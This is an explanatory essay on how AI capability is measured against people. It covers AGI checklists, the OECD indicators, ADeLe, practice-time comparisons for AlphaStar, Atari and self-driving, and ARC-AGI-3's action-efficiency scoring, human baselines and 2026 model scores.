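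Real models have profiles like this, as the gap between their verbal and perceptual scores on the Wechsler tests showed. Critics call such abilities "jagged", meaning that a system is excellent at some things and poor at others that people find no harder. A jagged profile is compatible with a strong general factor, because each new model can improve at everything and keep the same gaps. Jaggedness is also relative to the human profile. If the norms were based on the three models above, Eli's abilities would look jagged, because Eli's vocabulary would be unusually small for someone so good at puzzles.

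### A checklist of human abilities

One response is to test many abilities separately and report a score for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory places g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

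The definition uses ten broad areas, each worth 10 points:

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
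| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, where 100% represents a well-educated adult, but it earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which requires a system to learn something new and still know it later. A person with that profile would have severe amnesia, and a total of 57% would describe them poorly.

The total also depends on the rule for combining the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets strengths hide weaknesses, and proposes another way to combine the scores. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

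*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the areas in advance prevents a developer from passing the test by choosing the areas where its system excels. But the definition doesn't specify whether performing when prompted is enough, and it leaves out the ability to act autonomously.

The ten areas are based on how people differ, and models may differ in other ways. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to fall into four groups taken from the theory behind the ten areas, but their four-group model didn't fit the data. Besides the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with subject knowledge. The list is still useful as a checklist of things that people can do, but it is less convincing as a description of how a machine's abilities are organised.

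Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kinds of task a system should be able to do, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available. The scores are not based on a fixed set of questions or on a sample of well-educated adults. In August 2026 the definition's official website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so those scores don't show how close current models are to meeting the definition.

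### The OECD's five levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants policymakers to be able to follow AI without relying on developers' claims. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, with no overall score. The areas are language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Level 5 stands for full human capacity, and the lower levels draw on research into how people develop, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*.

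Experts described each level and matched existing systems to it. In the 2025 edition, the best language models were at about level 3 for language, and GPT-4o was at level 2 for social interaction. The levels form only an ordinal scale.

Even within one area, a single level can hide different strengths and weaknesses. Sony's robot dog AIBO is also at level 2 for social interaction. It has a body and a basic identity, which GPT-4o lacks, but it is worse at solving social problems. For problem solving, the experts put language models at level 3 for coping with problems in everyday language but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle, and didn't settle on one overall level.

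These ratings are now old, and the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping them up to date as a priority for 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) has already matched the separate indicators to occupations. It found that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision, a difference that an AI system's IQ would not show.

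### Rating the questions instead of the test-takers

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in 2026, introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The method starts from what each question requires, described along 18 dimensions. Eleven are abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five are fields of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

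For each dimension, the researchers wrote a scale from 0 (the question doesn't need it) to 5 or more, with three example questions at every level. In one well-known story, Sally looks for her marble where she left it, although Anne has moved it. Predicting where Sally will look may require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in working with quantities.

GPT-4o then used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs closely, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

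A model's ability on a dimension is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, measured on questions that demand no more than that level on any other dimension. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding many more level-5 questions could lower the model's accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

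The ability score also stays the same when other models are added to the comparison, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index or a general factor. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier factor analysis of language models by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, whereas Ilić and Gignac found one. Human populations change slowly enough for factors to be fairly stable, but the population of AI models changes within months.

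The best evidence for ADeLe is that it predicts which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict success from the demand levels. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the words in the question, and with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the full text. The scores below are the chance that a predictor gives a question the model got right a higher probability of success than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

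| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The demand levels predict a model's performance best where the material is least familiar, which is where a prediction is most useful. They also show that questions people would call demanding are often hard for a model. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models match much more closely here than on the matrix puzzles and the chemistry test, probably in part because ADeLe's questions range from very easy to graduate level.

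Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. On the measure in the table, the 2025 paper gives these two models 0.88 and 0.87 for familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 for new ones. The predictions are still good, but these scores don't mean that the method is right about 88 questions in 100.

Predictions were worse for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, at 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suspect that too few questions were hard enough to challenge it. This is a bigger problem for the models of late 2026, for which most of the questions are even easier. The questions are also text-only, so the profile leaves out tasks with pictures, on which models' performance has been most uneven.

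ADeLe borrows less from human psychology than the AGI definition does. Its list of abilities combines theories of human intelligence, including Cattell-Horn-Carroll, with research on animals and AI. It leaves out working memory and processing speed, which Zhou and colleagues consider uninformative for machines. But its scales still use human terms. The levels for academic knowledge follow the stages of schooling, from primary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5, and the scale for the amount of work in a question is based on how long a competent person would need to answer it.

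### Giving the levels a human meaning

ADeLe's levels don't by themselves show how many people could reach them. The original rule of thumb was that about one person in ten can answer questions at the top of the first level, one in 100 at the top of the second, and so on. Nobody had checked whether this held, or whether it held equally for logic and history.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace the rule with data. They define a question's level as

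level = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, one person in 1,000 succeeds at level 3. If B is 3, one in 27 does. A model at level 3 on two dimensions could therefore be exceptional by human standards on one and merely good on the other. After adjusting for this, Romero and colleagues found that current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

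Their human results come from five sources, including PISA and TIMSS, two international school tests. None covers the whole world, and teenagers still at school may remember more geometry than their parents. So the researchers gave a language model each question, the success rate of the people who answered it and a description of those people, and asked it to estimate the rate for humanity as a whole.

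In tests, the method predicted a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best versions made only small errors. But everyone in those samples had taken the test, so the language model's estimates for people in the reference population who never take such tests remain untested.

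## Learning time counted in hours of practice

Practice time, such as OpenAI Five's 180 years a day, measures a system's training instead of its ability. It is the time a person would need to go through the same training at normal speed. A program that plays 1,000 ten-minute games has had about a week of practice, even if it plays them all at once and finishes in ten minutes.

People usually quote practice time to show how slowly machines learn. The totals can reach thousands of years, but they depend heavily on what counts as experience. The comparison with people also depends on what those people already knew.

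### AlphaStar's 13,300 years

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to reach Grandmaster, the game's highest league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its two stages of training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from recordings of 971,000 games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. Then 12 versions of it improved by reinforcement learning, playing against one another and against older copies for 44 days. The final versions ranked above 99.8% of players.

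The paper doesn't convert this into years, but a 2026 LessWrong post does, using the paper's figures. A game lasts about ten minutes, so 971,000 games last about 9.7 million minutes, or 18.5 years. Each recording has two players, so counting both would double the total.

The games that AlphaStar played against itself take more steps:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions each version learned from, per second | 50,000 | Reported |
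| New decisions per second, if each was used twice | 25,000 | Inferred from the reported reuse of data |
| New decisions per second for all 12 versions | 300,000 | Reported number of versions |
| Game time per decision | 0.369 seconds | Reported average, assumed to hold throughout training |
| Game time per second of training | 110,700 seconds, or 31 hours | Multiplication |
| Game time over 44 days | 13,300 years | Assumes training never paused or slowed |

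If the 50,000 decisions were all new, the total would be about 26,700 years. Other figures in the paper allow a rough check. Each of the 12 versions had 16,000 games running at once, and 192,000 games running at normal speed for 44 days would add up to about 23,000 years. The paper doesn't give the speed of the games, but the total is probably right to within a factor of two or three.

The choice of whose practice to count matters more. Dividing 13,300 years among the 12 versions gives about 1,100 years each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced an earlier version of the system, also counted per version and reported up to 200 years each after 14 days of training. A human player's total doesn't include their opponents' practice, so 1,100 years is the fairer figure to compare with a person's. It is slightly too low because DeepMind trained some of the 12 versions only to find weaknesses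 in the others.

Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning*, collected data on 3,360 StarCraft II players. Excluding the most extreme answers, those who answered the survey had played for 545 hours on average. Professionals practised six to nine hours a day, six days a week, which adds up to about 23,000 hours over ten years. AlphaStar's 1,100 years are continuous play, so they contain 9.7 million hours, roughly 400 times the professional's ten-year total.

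Even within AlphaStar's training, the amount learned per hour varied. AlphaStar learned far more from an hour of good players' games than from an hour of playing against itself. The 18.5 years of human games made it better than most human players, and Vinyals and colleagues found that human data was also critical to the success of the reinforcement learning.

### Two hours of Atari

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) write in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that a person would need tens of thousands of years to get as much practice as OpenAI Five and the Go program AlphaGo had. Their own work uses Atari 100k, a test that gives a program only 100,000 steps in each of 26 old video games, which is 111 minutes of play at normal speed. The limit matches the roughly two hours that a professional games tester had to practise before setting the human scores.

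Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, claim "super-human performance" on this test. They put the games on a common scale with this formula:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

A program that presses buttons at random scores 0, and one that equals the tester scores 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Here are seven of its 26 results:

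| Game | Random play | Human tester | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The program beat the tester on 15 of the 26 games. Two of those, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about two fifths of its mean score. It did best at games that reward quick reactions with frequent points, and worst at games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Private Eye, it barely did better than random play.

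Researchers have since moved towards measures that a few very high scores can't inflate, such as the average of the middle half of the results. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a new record on that measure.

The tester and EfficientZero V2 both had about two hours with each game, but the program got much more than two hours' worth of training from that time, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. It stored every step it played and trained on the stored steps repeatedly, a method called replay. It also learned a model of the game, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and used the model to try out actions without playing them.

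The settings that Wang and colleagues list allow a rough estimate of this hidden experience. The program made about one update to its network for every real step, and each update used 256 stored steps. In the Atari games, each search through possible actions involved 16 imagined steps, and the program searched again from old positions when it replayed them. If it did so once for every replayed step, the totals for a single game are:

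| What counts as practice | Steps | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Real play | 100,000 | 111 minutes |
| Replayed steps | 25.6 million | 20 days |
| Imagined steps | 410 million | 10 months |

Ten months of imagined play is less useful than ten months of real play, because it all derives from the same 111 minutes of real play and the model's predictions can be wrong. Still, much of the learning happens in imagined play. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes a similar design in which real play is used only to build the model, and all the trial and error takes place inside the model.

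Byrnes objects to leaving out practice done in the head when comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from 40 million games against itself. If somebody showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest in its head, he would find that interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. He adds that a person replaying a chess game in their head notices little else, so the replay takes the place of other experience.

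This is a good argument against the two-hour comparison, because the tester had to fit any imagining into the two hours, while the program's imagining didn't count toward them. One reader asked whether people might also run through imagined experience unconsciously, much faster than real time. If they did, the human total would be too low as well, but Byrnes doesn't find the idea plausible.

The two-hour figure is still the right one for some purposes. Someone training a robot that can break or needs human supervision wants to limit its hours of practice in the real world, and will use extra computation to do so. But the figure doesn't measure how much a machine learns from a given amount of computation and practice combined.

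### What people know before they start

The tester also had years of experience before the two hours began. Somebody who sees a ladder in a new game will try to climb it, but a program that starts from nothing must first learn that ladders can be climbed. This prior knowledge might explain why people do so well at games like Private Eye.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They built a game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, fetch a key and reach a door. To take prior knowledge away, they made versions that looked different but had the same layout and solution. For each version they recruited 120 new players, who knew the controls but not the goal.

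| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
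| All of these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. In the last version, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay. The slowest players were probably the most likely to quit, so the 20-minute figure may be too low.

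No learning program could solve this game, so the researchers tested one on a smaller game of the same kind. People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the graphics hid what things were. The program took about 4 million in both versions, and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on also made no significant difference to it. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, because its type of network has a built-in assumption that they do.

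The experiment shows that people's speed depends heavily on what they already know, but not that prior knowledge explains their whole lead over the program. Changing the small game's appearance cut that lead from about 1,300 times to 600 times. Hiding all the cues in the large game slowed people by a factor of 11. The same slowdown on the small game would still have left them more than 100 times faster than the program.

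Some of the players' remaining lead could come from knowledge that the experiment didn't remove. They still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues reversed gravity and scrambled the keys as well, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The rest of the lead could come from a better way of learning, but this experiment can't separate that from the effect of prior knowledge.

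Another way to test the idea is to give a program human-like knowledge. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built EMPA, a program with built-in assumptions that a game consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that objects affect each other only by touching. EMPA infers the rules that best explain the game events, and plans how to touch objects whose effects it hasn't yet learned.

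They compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, in which every object was a plain coloured block. Their measure of learning efficiency was:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / actions taken)

Someone who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 actions gets an efficiency score of 0.005. Someone who completes two of the five in 250,000 actions gets 0.0000032, which is about 1,600 times lower. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and often higher than theirs. DDQN, a standard learning program without EMPA's assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of those.

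So a machine can learn new games about as fast as people if it starts with suitable assumptions. But EMPA's assumptions were unusually suitable, because it searched for the rules among descriptions written in the same programming language as the games, so the correct rules were nearly always among the options. It also received a list of the objects and their positions, whereas people had to look at the screen. And the game paused until EMPA moved, but kept running while people decided what to do.

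Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits the assumptions less well. EMPA also does not show whether people acquired their own assumptions through evolution or earlier experience, or whether a network could learn equally good ones.

### Learning to drive

Driving is the most common everyday example of the gap. A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with the company's supervised self-driving software switched on. If all these cars averaged 30 miles an hour, the comparison depends on the teenager's earlier life as follows:

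| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the road | 6.7 million hours (760 years) | 333 million hours (38,000 years) |
| Compared with 30 hours of practice | 220,000 times as much | 11 million times as much |
| Compared with 16 years of life, at 15 waking hours a day | 76 times as much | 3,800 times as much |

The first comparison leaves out everything the teenager learned about roads, pedestrians and moving objects before the first lesson. The second counts even hours of maths homework as driving practice. A fair ratio lies between the two, but nobody knows how much an hour of childhood contributes to driving.

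The machine's figure is just as uncertain. The miles a fleet has driven differ from the miles its software trained on, and they don't show how many the software needed. Waymo's total leaves out billions of simulated miles, which raise the same question as EfficientZero's imagined play. The companies also want a much safer driver than a teenager who has just passed the test.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the gap is at least 1,000- to 10,000-fold, even counting the teenager's earlier life. Tesla's miles fit that estimate, but Waymo's real miles alone don't.

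The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection, because people spend almost two decades in general training and only adapt to driving in the last 30 hours. Byrnes agrees that comparing the 30 hours with a fleet's miles is unfair, but says that his own point was different. He argues that no existing general learning program could learn to drive from 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla do, which is far harder.

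The post's main answer is that the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If one synapse counts as one parameter, which is only a rough convention, the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance, so a small one needs more miles of driving to perform as well.

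Patel replies that size can't explain so large a gap. In the formula researchers have fitted to language models, one part of a model's error shrinks as the model grows, and another shrinks roughly with the cube root of the amount of data. The two parts are about equal in a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. An infinitely large model would have no error from its size, so its error from data could double without making the total worse. It could therefore match the original model with about 8 times less data (2 cubed). Patel puts the reduction at about 10 times, but estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than the models.

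His argument is convincing for large language models but weaker for cars, whose networks are much smaller than their developers would choose. Suppose that nine tenths of a car network's avoidable error comes from its size and the rest from limited data. Without the size limit, the error from limited data could grow tenfold before the total error exceeded its current level, so the network would need only about a thousandth of the data. Whether driving follows the same formula is uncertain, but the size limit could account for much of the gap in driving.

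It doesn't fully answer Byrnes, though. A research group could run his experiment in a simulator, where the network wouldn't have to fit in a car. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That is far less practice than the fleets have had, but hundreds of times more than a teenager's 30 hours. The post also says that some of the ideas needed to learn the way people do are still missing, and that they will probably require more computation.

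Patel's best evidence that prior knowledge isn't the whole explanation is that language models with a great deal of it still need far more practice than people to learn a new skill. To teach a trained model a new professional skill, companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The post's counterexample is that such models learn quickly from examples in the prompt, but this doesn't change their parameters, so they lose what they learned when the next conversation starts.

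## Scoring how fast a system learns new games against people

Hours of practice are a poor measure of learning for a system that picks up a new task in minutes after training on trillions of words. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. By this definition, a program that needed millions of games to become unbeatable at chess is very skilled but not necessarily intelligent.

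Under this definition, two systems that reach the same skill are equally intelligent only if they began with the same priors, had the same amount of experience, and faced tasks that differed equally from what they already knew. Chollet also gave a formula, but it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which nobody can compute in general.

He also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, two of the benchmarks AI IQ uses, give every solver the same examples, so they can't show which solvers need fewer. Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, also later suspected that developers' training data covered the format too well. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), notes that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number code for colours although the prompt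 never mentioned it.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, lets the player decide what to try. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing changes until they act. Nobody tells them the goal or what the controls do. To minimize the prior knowledge required, the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player still needs some basic assumptions, such as that objects persist, that they can fall or bounce, and that some of them pursue goals.

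### From actions to a percentage

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). An action is any move that affects the game, and reasoning between moves doesn't count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this rule for each level that a system completes:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula, which applies the cap after squaring, so a system reaches the maximum score once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

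A game's score is the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. A system that finishes the first four of five levels at human pace therefore gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 66.7%, and playing those four levels faster wouldn't raise its score. The final score is a plain average over all games.

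ARC Prize scores levels separately because their lengths differ. In one game, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first fewer than five, so a total for the whole game would mostly reflect the long levels. Later levels count for more because they require what the player learned earlier, while luck can be enough to win an early one. Random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 tries. The cap keeps a single shortcut from dominating the score. Without it, a system that found a 2-action solution where people needed 20 would score 10,000% on that level.

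ARC Prize squares the efficiency ratio to penalise trial and error. Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous. This grading choice magnifies gaps. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% and one that needs three times as many scores 11%, so the first appears more than twice as good when it is only one and a half times as efficient.

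Taking the square root would recover the true ratio for one level but not for a published total, which mixes slow play with unfinished levels. In a five-level game, a score of 20% could mean two levels at human pace, or all five with about 2.2 times as many actions. Readers therefore can't infer from the total alone how many games a system solved, though Alberto, in the Algorithmic Bridge newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took that model's score of 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one in ten. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so one that would have finished with six times as many gets zero instead of 2.8%.

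### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session at a testing centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore follows from how the games were chosen, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

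ARC Prize counted only a person's first attempt at a game, because later attempts would measure memorisation (*ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*). It also did not use data from people who had played an early version online, because some of them might have practised before logging in.

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, fewest first. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the upper median, which is third place when four or five people finish, and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. And under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline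 on every level but one still scored below 100%. For example, someone far ahead on the first four of five levels who took twice the baseline number of actions on the last would score 75% under the old cap and 85% under the new one.

Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. When two or three people finish a level, the second-best player is also the upper median. This is true of the final level in five of the 25 public games, and in eight more the baseline moves only from second place to third. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that the baselines for 15 games republished in April rose by 11.3% in total, though changes to the games may explain part of that. A rise of 11.3% would increase the level score for a given number of actions by 24%. That makes little difference to a model scoring 0.3%, but it could add 12 percentage points to one scoring 50%.

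Completion rates varied widely between games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across the public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The published results don't support Alberto's claim that humans reliably score over 90%. Exactly ten people tried five of the public games. Given the levels they reached, their average score on those games could not have exceeded about 67%, however efficiently they played. They might well have done better with more time, since testers asked them to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30. The pay also gave them a reason to give up on hard games. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes this criticism of the sessions for the previous benchmark, and puts the average person's score on that benchmark at about 53%,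 instead of the 100% on the leaderboard.

The baseline also comes only from people who completed the level. The slower of the two people, out of 14, who got as far as bp35's last level sets the baseline there, while the baseline on an easy first level may be close to a typical player's performance. So "median human" refers to a more select group as the games get harder, and the harder levels have the most weight. ARC Prize didn't select participants for any skill, but they had to be able to come to a testing centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday.

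### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the revised rule Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, having been third before, so the order of such low scores means very little. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. Then scores rose quickly:

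| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3% is OpenAI's own result, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's table of best results, which doesn't list the setup, but a score that far above 79% must come from the adapted setup. Mowshowitz also quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

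The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, every model gets the same short prompt and keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and its hidden reasoning is lost after each move. The adapted setup uses the developer's own software to preserve that reasoning and condense long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort. The article also corrects a popular comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the two setups and which TNW's own launch coverage had repeated. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

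ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard setup on the grounds that it gives everyone the same minimal interface, and says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models. But the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players didn't forget their reasoning after every key press.

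Neither setup allows strategies written for particular games. Early tests had shown that such strategies can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with software built by a team at Duke University, but its score on another was 0% with or without the software.

### Does 100% mean learning as fast as a person?

ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level. The formula is slightly more lenient, because a strong result on one level can make up for a weaker one on another. In a five-level game, a system that gets the maximum score on the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%. But it must complete every level, which most of the human players did not do.

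The score is also capped, so it can't show how far ahead of people a system is. ARC Prize therefore published the action counts for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in the adapted setup. The model beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. A level completed with that reduction would score about 430% without the cap. *Witness* (2026), which applies RHAE to another set of puzzle games, also reports uncapped scores. Its human reference is the average for members of the research team who hadn't seen the rules, so an RHAE of 50% there isn't equivalent to 50% on ARC-AGI-3.

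Using half as many actions doesn't necessarily mean learning twice as fast. Suppose a level takes at least 20 actions even for someone who knows it perfectly. If a person needs 40 and a system needs 25, the system used 38% fewer actions in total, but only five beyond the minimum, compared with the person's 20. A system might also explore as much as a person and save actions later by planning a shorter route. The total doesn't distinguish faster learning from better planning. ARC Prize found that once the best models work out a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected inefficient exploration to remain a weakness of AI even on games that AI could solve.

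The human players also had a time limit and earned money for finishing games, so trying something often made more sense than thinking about it. A model, by contrast, can reason at length before each move without affecting its score. If people had been given an hour per game and a bonus for saving actions, they would probably have used fewer, making the human baseline harder to match.

ARC Prize says action counts make people and machines comparable because they measure how much experience each needed inside the game. Action counts leave out the money spent. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set used to test commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run cost about $4,100, or $75 per game. The human players received roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

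The larger omission is what a person or model learned before the first move. ARC-AGI-3 removes many of the familiar visual cues that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' experiments, but a person may still know that games have levels and that arrow keys usually move something. Models have been trained on vast amounts of text about games, and nobody knows how to adjust the scores for either kind of prior knowledge.

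Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize released the first three public games in July 2025, and anyone could have generated similar ones from then on. ARC Prize keeps the test games private and tries to make them unlike the public ones, so models can't memorise the solutions, but they can still practise this kind of game. When Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% a year later, ARC Prize attributed its lead to better reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Practice on similar games could also have contributed, and no one can separate the two effects from the scores alone.

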